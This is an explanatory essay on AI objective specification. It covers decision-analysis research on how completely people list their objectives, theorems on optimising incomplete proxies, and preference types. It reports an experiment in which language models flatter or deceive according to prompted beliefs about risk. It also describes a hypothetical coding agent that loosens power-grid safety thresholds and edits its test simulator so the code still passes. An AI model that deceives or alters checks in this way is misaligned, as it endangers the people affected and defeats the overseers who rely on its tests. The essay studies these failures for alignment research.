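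In a second model by Xu and colleagues, an agent chooses between an honest action worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception has the higher expected value only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 80%, so that deceiving is worth −60 on average. If the agent can't assign this a probability above 10%, repeated failures raise its estimate only to 10%, so it still values deception at 80 and never stops deceiving.

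Xu and colleagues tested both predictions on language models from six families, all released by 2025. They added the results of up to ten recent choices to the prompt, without retraining the models, and let each model choose again, 50 times in a row. In the approval task, the models almost never chose flattery when honesty was usually rewarded and flattery usually wasn't. Results varied widely when both rewards were likely, and the models switched most often when both were unlikely.

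In the deception task, the prompt also set the models' beliefs about risk. Models with an overconfident prompt deceived nearly every time, even when the chance of being caught approached 100%, while models with a pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models whose prompt allowed for both high and low risk deceived less as the real risk rose, although they often didn't stop entirely. This last result doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion that behaviour was completely decoupled from the real risk. The experiment shows that an assumption in a prompt can outweigh a run of contrary results. To explain flattery or deception in ordinary use, the theory would also need evidence that training gives models fixed beliefs of this kind, which the experiment doesn't provide.

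The theory exposes a weakness in the formal checks that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes. Xu and colleagues point out that a policy can pass every check inside a misspecified model and still be disastrous in reality. They recommend restricting what the agent can believe, so that no belief it can hold makes an unsafe action look best. In the deception example, the agent would have to be unable to believe that the risk is below 45%.

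That limit depends on the payoffs. If successful deception were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 90%, and an agent that always assumed a risk of at least 50% might deceive again. The designer would have to foresee the largest payoff the agent could ever be offered. The utility function in this example also needs fixing, because it scores undetected deception ten times as high as honesty.

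## How completely people can list their objectives

Even with an accurate model of the world, an agent pursues only the objectives in its utility function, and the principal has to think of those objectives first. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make difficult choices, have a standard way of turning a list of objectives into a utility function. Some have measured how much people leave off the list.

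### From a list to a function

An analyst asks the principal what they want, then separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. A traveller may want a large airline only because they expect it to cancel fewer flights. A utility function that rewards both the airline's size and a low chance of cancellation counts the same wish twice. The same objective can be a means for one person and fundamental for another, as when one employee takes a course to get a pay rise and another to learn.

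Each fundamental objective then needs an attribute that measures it. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes building a utility function with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One attribute was the percentage of requested blood that the hospital didn't have in stock. The other was the percentage of blood that nobody used within its legal lifetime, usually 21 days. Ordering more blood reduces shortages but increases waste.

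Scoring every combination of levels is rarely possible. Ten attributes with five levels each have almost ten million combinations. The additive form, a central topic of Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, needs only ten separate functions and ten weights:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of its attribute to 1 at the best, and the weights k add up to 1. To set a weight, the analyst describes an outcome with that attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. The principal then considers a gamble that gives either the best level of every attribute or the worst level of every attribute, and says what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as good as the described outcome. An answer of 30% means a weight of 0.3.

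In practice, people often rate each attribute on its own scale and skip the gambles. Dyer and Smith point out in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) that this method assumes the principal can compare strengths of preference, such as whether cutting a journey from 40 hours to 30 is as big an improvement as cutting it from 30 to 20.

The additive form is correct only if the principal doesn't care which levels occur together. Panchal gives a test with two coin tosses in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook. One toss gives either the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both. The other gives the best level of one attribute and the worst of the other, and the coin decides which attribute gets its best level. Each attribute has a 50% chance of its best level in either toss, so an additive function scores the two tosses equally.

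Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example that fails the test. Someone assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A coin toss between both and neither has an expected utility of 2.5, while a coin toss between health alone and wealth alone has an expected utility of 1.5. No additive function can reproduce these utilities, for the same reason that no Markov reward could express a preference for flying both legs of a return trip on the same airline.

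These preferences are still fairly regular, because the person prefers a higher chance of health whether or not they are wealthy, and a higher chance of wealth whether or not they are healthy. Analysts call this utility independence. For two attributes, Keeney states that it leaves only two possibilities, the additive form and a multiplicative one:

1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁u₁) × (1 + k·k₂u₂)

If we rescale the example so that having both health and wealth is worth 1, health has a weight of 0.4 and wealth 0.2. The weights add up to less than 1 because having both is worth more than the sum of having each alone, and k is 5. With more attributes, the formula has more factors, and it also requires that trade-offs between some pairs of attributes not depend on the levels of the others.

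Fare and refundability interact in this way in the booking example. The formula adds $100 for a refundable ticket whatever the fare, but if the traveller has an 11% chance of cancelling, a refund on a $300 fare is worth only about $33.

### What people leave off the list

All of these steps assume that the list is complete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this assumption by asking people to write down every objective that mattered to them in a real decision. The participants then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and matched their own entries to the ticked items. Any ticked item without a match was an objective they recognised but had not listed themselves.

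| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 MBA students | 70 executive MBA students | 28 MBA students |
| Decision | Choice of MBA programme (already made) | Choice of MBA programme (already made) | Choice of summer internship (still open) |
| Relevant items ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Matched to their own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

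The students in Study 1 wrote down 7.4 objectives on average, some of which matched nothing on the master list. When they ranked their ten most important objectives, 71% had not written down at least one of their top five, and 10% had not written down the most important one.

They ranked the objectives straight after the matching, so they may have favoured the ones they had thought of themselves. In Study 2, the students ranked their top ten about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. This time, 79% had missed at least one of their top five and 35% had missed the most important one.

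Bond and colleagues also describe a company whose executives had much more help listing their objectives. In the 1990s, the disc-drive maker Seagate was combining about a dozen software firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, employees, shareholders and society in turn, and sent each executive a list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, the executives had named 14 of them, or 36%. Five of the 12 had not mentioned making significant profits, and only one had mentioned being a good corporate citizen.

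The 36% partly reflects differences in what the executives cared about or knew, because they didn't each tick objectives on a master list. This is still a problem when the principal is an organisation, because no single executive could have supplied the whole list, though several together may be able to. Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, surveyed 71 people involved in five real decisions about wastewater in Switzerland. Unaided, they named an average of 3.3 objectives each. With the survey's help, five to nine people were enough to produce the full set of 30 to 38 objectives for each decision.

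### Forgetting or suggestion

Ticking a box is easy, and a master list may persuade people that they care about something they would never have missed. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and had little reason to appear thorough. They also point to the ratings in Study 3, where students gave an average of 7.4 out of 9 to objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had only recognised, on a scale that started at 1. A made-up objective, mentoring other employees, got 2.9. Improving communication skills, which only five students had ticked, got 4.7 from the whole group.

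The ratings show that students didn't value every objective the researchers presented. But the ratings don't rule out suggestion, because a student could start to value "meeting interesting people" only after reading the phrase and still rate it highly five days later.

Better evidence comes from prompts that don't name any objectives. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then tried again with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". On average, their first lists covered 9.6 of the 21.9 items they later ticked on a master list. The second attempt covered another 2.9, about a quarter of what was missing, and the students rated these additions almost as highly as their original entries. At least some of the gap is therefore due to forgetting, although the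 headings may also have suggested a few ideas. It is not known how much of the rest is forgetting.

The master lists also mixed means with fundamental objectives. The internship list included "enhances my resume", "helps me make good networking contacts" and "could lead to a full-time offer from that firm". If a student wants a better resume only as a way to get a good job, they can write "get a good job after graduation", omit the resume, and still leave nothing out of their utility function. Bond and colleagues deliberately didn't separate the two kinds, because an objective that is a means for one person may be fundamental for another. The finding that people miss about half of their objectives is therefore not an estimate of the share of fundamental objectives they miss.

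### More time and better prompts

The students in Study 3 had a week to think about their internships, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still missed more than half of the items they later ticked. The study had no comparison group with less time, so it doesn't show how much the week helped.

In a 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship and then to add to the list. The students listed 6.4 objectives on average at first. One group then only reviewed its list, while the other five first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little effort.

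| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then "at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then "at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then "at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |

The students added little on a second look unless they had a reason to think that something was missing. When asked for more objectives, they listed more, and on average the additions were rated as highly as the original entries, so the students weren't just padding their lists. The categories added no reliable benefit beyond the warning. This fits the Swiss survey, in which Haag and colleagues found that only a master list made a substantial difference, raising the average to 12 objectives.

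People also tend to think about one part of a decision and neglect others. When Bond and colleagues sorted the objectives from the 2008 MBA study into four groups, students had listed an average of 2.6 objectives from their best-covered group and 0.6 from their worst-covered group. If they had missed objectives at random, these averages would have been about 1.8 and 1.4.

Giving people examples can make them miss more objectives. In another 2010 experiment, some students saw four sample objectives before listing their reasons for choosing an MBA programme. They later recognised 10.8 objectives on average that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm.

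### From human decisions to AI agents

Participants in these studies listed objectives for their own decisions, and Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse choices. A student who forgets to list location will probably notice the omission when an offer arrives from a distant city. An agent that relies only on a utility function built from the same list gives location zero weight, which can lead to a bad choice when it searches through many options.

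The principal may also notice a missing objective if the agent shows its choice before acting. Someone who asked for the cheapest flight will probably remember that travel time matters when they see a 41-hour journey. This works for a single booking, but not for thousands of decisions that nobody reviews or for consequences that appear only later.

An agent with a good world model can also fill in missing means objectives. If it knows that the student wants a good job after graduation, it can work out that contacts help, but it can't tell from the model alone that the student wants to spend the summer near their family. It may be able to infer objectives that most people share from what it has learned from human writing.

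### Help from language models

Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested how well a language model could list the objectives for a decision. They asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, for objectives in the settings of six published decision analyses, on subjects such as evacuating buildings and planning cybersecurity. They scored each list from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and researchers who wrote the original analyses reviewed the scores.

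Most objectives were reasonable individually. The median score was 5 for whether an agent or organisation could measure them and 6.25 for whether people could understand them. The lists as a whole scored badly, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 3 for avoiding redundancy. Most lists contained 20 objectives, many of them means rather than ends. The lists for evacuating a building left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives, and those for self-driving cars left out speed and comfort. Keeney, who wrote the original evacuation analysis, considered both evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for a serious analysis.

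Telling the model to avoid means objectives and explaining the nine properties raised only 15 of 54 scores and lowered six. In two of the settings, Simon and Siebert also gave it advice on how to think of objectives and then an expert's critique of its first attempt. The lists shrank to six objectives and became much less redundant. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one setting and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other, so the extra help mainly led the model to drop bad entries and did little to help it find missing ones.

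Models have improved greatly since then, and current ones would probably score higher. But even experts struggle to distinguish means from ends. Simon and Siebert criticised the model's lists for military energy planning for including logistics, which the original analysis treated as a means. Yet when they later merged a human list with a new model-generated one, they kept "minimize logistical burden" as essential.

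The study compares models with experts, so it doesn't show whether a model helps principals recall their own objectives. Like a master list, a model's list may suggest objectives to people rather than remind them of their own. It may also narrow their thinking, as the four MBA examples did. Simon and Siebert therefore recommend that people write their own list before seeing the model's. *Thinking Twice* (2026) supports this order with an experiment on decisions rather than lists. People who decided first and then received AI assistance reflected more critically and performed better than people who had assistance from the start or never had it.

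A model can also ask questions instead of proposing answers. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted reflection before meetings, describes earlier work in which a model interviewed people and asked for clarification and deeper explanations. An agent could likewise start by warning the principal that first lists usually miss about half of what matters, then ask for more objectives before showing its own list.

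## What an incomplete objective costs when it is optimised

An incomplete objective does harm when the things the principal cares about compete for limited resources, because the agent can then raise its score by taking resources away from whatever the objective leaves out. If the agent can improve everything in the objective without drawing on anything else, the omissions do no harm, even if they make up half of what matters.

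*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this competition mathematically. A state s of the world has L attributes, and the principal's utility U rises with each of them. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents them all from being high at once. C also rises with each attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The proxy objective includes fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes. The agent changes the world gradually until its proxy score is as high as the limit allows.

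### What happens to the attributes left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the proxy score. The agent could then raise its score by spending that resource on an attribute the proxy includes, so it would not have settled.

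One example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the designer's utility U is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The designer measures only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is very hard to.

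The system starts with high diversity and well-being. As an illustration that isn't in the paper, suppose the four levels are 1, 1, 7 and 7, no level can fall below 0, and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. If the agent raises both equally and lowers the other two equally, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
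| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity gains about seven times as much revenue. At 5, 5, 5, 5 the trade is one for one, and this is the best state the limit allows. At 7, 7, 1, 1 giving up a little diversity gains only a seventh as much revenue, but the agent continues because diversity has no weight in its score. Continuing from there to the end adds about 0.1 to the proxy and lowers true utility by about 1.9.

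Whether the principal ends up worse off than before depends on the starting point, because a principal who has already arranged the world well has more to lose. If all four attributes had started at 1, optimising the incomplete proxy would have raised U from 4 to 14.1.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar result from the economics of incentives. It adapts a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which someone divides effort between several tasks. Given the paper's five axioms, an optimised agent puts too little effort into any dimension of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. The paper also predicts that this problem will worsen as agents get more tools, because the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of tool combinations, while evaluation grows much more slowly.

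### When the loss has no limit

In the content example, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which an incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least u is compact. Here, that means the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so changing the world far enough in any direction either violates the resource limit or brings utility below u.

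The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every attribute it omits and every utility level u, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below if that attribute's lowest possible level is low enough.

Compactness leads to this because it guarantees that, among the states with a utility of at least u, some state has the highest proxy score. If the unmentioned attribute has room to fall from there, the agent can lower it a little and raise a mentioned one, which gives a higher proxy score than any state with a utility of at least u. An agent that approaches the highest possible score must therefore end up in states with a utility below u.

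An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much the result of optimising an incomplete objective can depend on how low the omitted attribute can fall. The principal values happiness x and beauty y equally, so U = x + y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The agent maximises only x, as a proxy for U. If beauty can't fall below 0, x and U both end at about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, x rises only to 4.32 and U drops to about −5.7. If it can fall to −100, U drops to about −95.7.

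Neth makes two criticisms of the theorem. The first is that it doesn't show that optimising a proxy does harm in any particular case, because lower limits on the attributes may protect the principal. If beauty has a minimum of 0, for example, a principal who starts at x = y = 2 gains from the proxy, since U rises from 4 to 4.25. The second is that the theorem's condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If U can't fall below 0, every state has a utility of at least 0, and the set of such states is unbounded. Yet replacing x + y with a bounded function that ranks the states in the same order doesn't change where the agent ends up.

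Both criticisms are right, and they narrow what the theorem shows. Many real attributes have a floor. For example, a recommendation system can't reduce the diversity of content any further once it shows everyone the same video, so a designer needs to know how bad that would be. Neth proposes a different condition, Balance, based on the idea that the best feasible states don't have all the unmentioned attributes at their minimum. If Balance holds, Theorem 1 implies that an agent that settles can't have reached one of the best states, although it may still have improved on the starting one.

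### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

A proxy that rises with every attribute the principal cares about can still cause these losses if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. These proxies do push the agent towards states where no attribute can rise without another falling. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes have bounded levels, for any such state there is a proxy that leads to it, however little the principal likes that state. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

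In the content example, a state with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0 is one of these states, and its utility is only 10. A proxy that weights revenue 100 times as heavily as each of the other attributes leads the agent close to that state, with a utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that ignored two attributes. If the proxy only doubles the weight on revenue, the agent ends with revenue at 7.6 and the others at 3.8, for a utility of 18.9 out of a possible 20.

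So a complete list works well here if its weights are roughly correct, but it can be worse than an incomplete one if they are wildly wrong. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

### Two remedies and what they need

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways the principal can gain from an incomplete proxy. For both, they assume that U and C are smooth and, roughly, that each further unit of an attribute is worth no more than the last and uses no fewer resources.

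One remedy is to let the objective depend on the full state of the world, including attributes it doesn't reward. The agent must keep every unrewarded attribute at its starting level, and the proxy gives the rewarded attributes the same score as the true utility function U does when the others are at those levels. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility.

Holding attributes constant prevents harm but can also prevent improvement. If diversity and well-being must stay at 7, their squares use up 98 of the 100 units, and 1 and 1 are the best levels of revenue and engagement that the remaining 2 units allow. The agent therefore cannot improve anything, although a better state exists. It must also hold constant many attributes that nobody has named. Impact penalties are meant to achieve this by discouraging changes to the world in general.

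The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the principal looks at the state of the world, then gives the agent a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the agent off. This isn't enough by itself, because the agent might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next update. If the principal has to plan for the worst case, the best choice is to switch the agent off immediately.

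Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to raise the mentioned ones. The principal looks at each attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resource that increase uses. At 1, 1, 7, 7 the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. If the mentioned attributes are the most sensitive ones, any small gain in the proxy also raises true utility. At 5, 5, 5, 5 all the sensitivities are equal, so the principal should stop the agent.

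The agent must also change the world only a little between updates to its proxy, and it mustn't interfere with those updates. The principal must be able to judge which attributes matter most at the moment, including those the current proxy leaves out. This is easier than writing down U, because the principal only has to notice what has become scarce. Bond and colleagues found that people recognise many objectives they fail to list, so a principal may well remember diversity once it starts to disappear. But they may not notice a slow decline in community well-being, which the designer left out because it was hard to measure.

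Updates also don't guarantee the best result. Suppose the proxy can include at most two of four attributes, whose levels have reached 4, 4, 4 and 7.2, with a utility of 19.2. The first three attributes are equally sensitive. If the proxy includes two of them, the agent may take resources from the third instead of the fourth, which has plenty to spare. Combining the remedies solves this. The principal includes the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, the agent holds the rest constant, and repeating this leads to the best state. But this requires the assumptions behind both remedies.

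### How much information a safe objective needs

This model assumes that a fixed number of attributes captures everything the principal cares about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* drops that assumption and examines how much a proxy of any form must convey about the principal's wishes.

The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. The agent in the model knows its environment and maximises the expected value of a fixed proxy. True scores lie between −1 and 1, and the paper compares the agent's expected true score with two reference points:

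- **Contemporary value** is the best expected score of any policy that somebody could choose without information about the environment or the principal's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value** is the best expected score when a highly capable agent maximises an objective that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

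The designer chooses a safety threshold between these two values, and any expected score below the threshold counts as catastrophic.

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about. The designer doesn't know the environment in advance, so the paper averages this probability over the possible environments.

The paper's Theorem 1 gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the true objective if the agent is to reach the threshold t:

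information ≥ (1 / highest attainability of any outcome) × D(t ‖ b)

The baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the score that a capable agent with an uninformed objective achieves. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and b:

D(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01, and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. Then D is about 2.33 bits, and the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

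A simple case in the paper explains both factors. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and 1% are safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will produce the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. If the proxy contains no information, that outcome is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the group. Any group could be the attainable one, so the proxy must contain this much information, on average, about each of the million groups.

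### When the bound matters

A 290-kilobyte file is small, with room for about 50,000 words of plain text. If the designer instead asks people to choose between pairs of outcomes, each answer carries at most one bit, so meeting the bound takes at least 2.3 million answers. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee that a proxy is safe, because the information may be about the wrong outcomes.

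The result is sensitive to attainability:

| Highest attainability | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

The baseline matters much less, since lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises D only from 2.3 to 5.6 bits. The bound is therefore demanding mainly when an agent can't be sure of bringing about any particular outcome. If even one outcome were certain to be attainable, the minimum would fall to 2.33 bits.

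For a coding agent, the paper suggests much larger numbers. An outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But D depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some safe outcome, and so on how rare safe outcomes are, rather than on the length of a complete record. For D to reach a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, only about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion could be safe. That is conceivable because nearly all possible sequences of characters are gibberish. But a designer could exclude most gibberish with a short rule, unless the principal's opinion of one sequence gives no information about their opinion of any other.

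### Patching failures one at a time

The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of outages, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This leaves the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

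A designer who sees this can change the reward to penalise looser thresholds and edits to the simulator. The paper accepts that designers can usually patch a failure once they identify it, so no single bad outcome is inevitable. But there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

Cross and colleagues show that a single wrong score in a proxy can be enough to make an agent cause a harmful outcome. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, and the trains crash if both turn. If the proxy scores the other three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest score, the agent causes a crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one wrong score can still have the same effect. A proxy chosen at random would probably not contain this error, but a maximising agent looks for the highest score, so it finds such an error if one exists.

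Patching works if failures show up while they are still easy to fix. A designer who checks the simulator regularly may catch the agent's edits early, but if nobody checks, the first sign of a problem may be the blackout.

### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the score of one outcome gives no information about the score of any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, because someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will almost certainly dislike one on Tuesday. A designer can convey both preferences with one rule.

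The paper's Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation by grouping outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true score, and the scores of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of a cell instead of a single outcome. A cell's attainability is the chance that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in it.

How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the cell's attainability is still one in a million, and the proxy still needs at least 2.3 million bits. The paper treats something close to this as natural, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But if each outcome is attainable independently of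 the others, the agent can reach at least one in 63% of environments, and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits.

Two records of a normal day on a power grid may differ only in the exact second of each sensor reading. Chance determines which one occurs, but a competent operator can reliably produce one or the other. The cell "the grid runs normally", which contains both records, may therefore be highly attainable. Other goals, such as repairing a particular fault, may be possible in some environments and impossible in others, however broadly the designer describes success.

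The theorems also assume that the principal's wishes are independent of what is attainable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give reasons to doubt this in a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They point out that the existing world carries information about what people want, because people have shaped it to suit themselves and continue to do so. People also evolved in it, which is why they want the oxygen that the air contains. If the states within an agent's reach tend to be ones that people like, a proxy needs to convey less about what they want. This advantage may shrink as agents become more capable, because they can reach states far from anything that people have made.

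Another assumption is that the designer fixes the proxy without knowing the details of the environment. In the case with a million groups, a designer who knew which group was attainable would need about 2.33 bits instead of 2.3 million. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* therefore suggests that agents keep learning what the designer wants as they work, from feedback, from asking about outcomes they are unsure of, and from the environment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular updates work for a similar reason, since the principal only has to judge what matters in the present state.

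Marklund and colleagues also came to think that the primordial value is a poor reference point, because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which isn't obvious. They now measure catastrophe on a scale from a baseline value to an orthogonal value. The baseline is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is that of a very simple course of events unrelated to the principal's wishes. In the computer game *Minecraft*, the baseline might be a city that a player keeps improving, and the orthogonal case a world of randomly placed blocks. An agent that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the baseline, while one that destroys most of the city ends up most of the way to the orthogonal value. This defines "catastrophic" more clearly, but the information bound relies on the older definition.

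### Limited optimisation pressure

An agent with no information is useless. Where the bound applies, a capable agent is catastrophic if it fully maximises a proxy with too little information. The paper's Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) shows that a designer can do better than the contemporary value by limiting how hard the agent optimises.

The agent starts from P₀, which gives equal probability to all the policies that look best without any information. It then chooses new probabilities P to maximise

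λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent stays with P₀. As λ grows, the agent moves further from P₀ to raise its proxy score. The solution multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λ × its proxy score), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The theorem is that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero give a higher expected true score than the contemporary value. It requires only that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true objective plus random noise. A little pressure shifts probability towards policies with higher proxy scores. The noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one, so its effect cancels out on average, while the faint copy consistently favours good ones.

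Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 policies. Of these, 500 are dull, with a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 0.5. Another 499 are helpful, with a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 0.8. The last exploits a flaw in the proxy, with a proxy score of 2 and a true score of 0.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
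| 2.5 | 2.2% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Moderate optimisation pressure gives a better average result than either extreme, because helpful policies are common and the exploit is rare. But even at the best of these settings, the exploit is 22 times as likely as with no pressure. A principal who wants to keep the chance of a disaster below 1% would have to accept a lower average result.

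How a designer limits the agent also matters. Cross and colleagues recommend considering quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. In this example, choosing from the top half of the policies gives an expected true score of 0.80 and a 0.2% chance of selecting the exploit, but choosing from the top 0.1% selects the exploit every time.

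Developers already limit optimisation, often by keeping a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning or by stopping the training early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that such limits also reduce the value the agent can produce. A designer can't work out which λ to choose from the theorem. The proxy score doesn't help either, because its expected value keeps rising after the true score has started to fall. To find the right pressure, the designer needs other evidence of how well the agent is serving the principal.

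## Stated, revealed and intended preferences

A principal's stated preferences are what they say they want, and their revealed preferences are what their choices indicate they want. These are the main evidence of the principal's intended preferences, which are what they actually want, but either can be misleading.

A slip of wording can make a stated preference differ from the intended one. Someone who asks an agent for a hotel in Portland, meaning the city in Maine, may get a room in Oregon. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate tasks, counts any departure by the agent from what the user expected as a failure. The Oregon booking is a failure by that standard, even though it fits the instruction.

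People's choices are a misleading guide to what they want when the choices come from a habit they wish they didn't have. Suppose Ana goes to bed each night with her alarm set for six, then turns it off when it rings and sleeps until eight. She says she wants to get up early, and she would thank anyone who got her out of bed. An assistant that learned only from what she does in the morning would keep her mornings free of appointments so she could sleep in.

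Some preferences form only when a person sees the option. For example, a couple might ask for a three-bedroom house, then visit a two-bedroom house with a walled garden and buy it. Their choice differs from their request, but neither was a mistake. It is unclear whether they wanted a garden before they saw one.

### Whether the preference exists before anyone asks

The couple may have wanted a garden all along and forgotten to say so, just as many of Bond and colleagues' students forgot objectives that they later ticked on a list. But sometimes people seem to have no settled preference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. In other studies it cites, the order of the questions changed how people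 judged their own values, and some people changed their minds about the Allais problem after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

If an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolates, they probably had no exact price in mind. They may still have had a rough range, and they presumably preferred paying less to paying more. In that case, they had part of the preference before being asked and formed the rest while answering.

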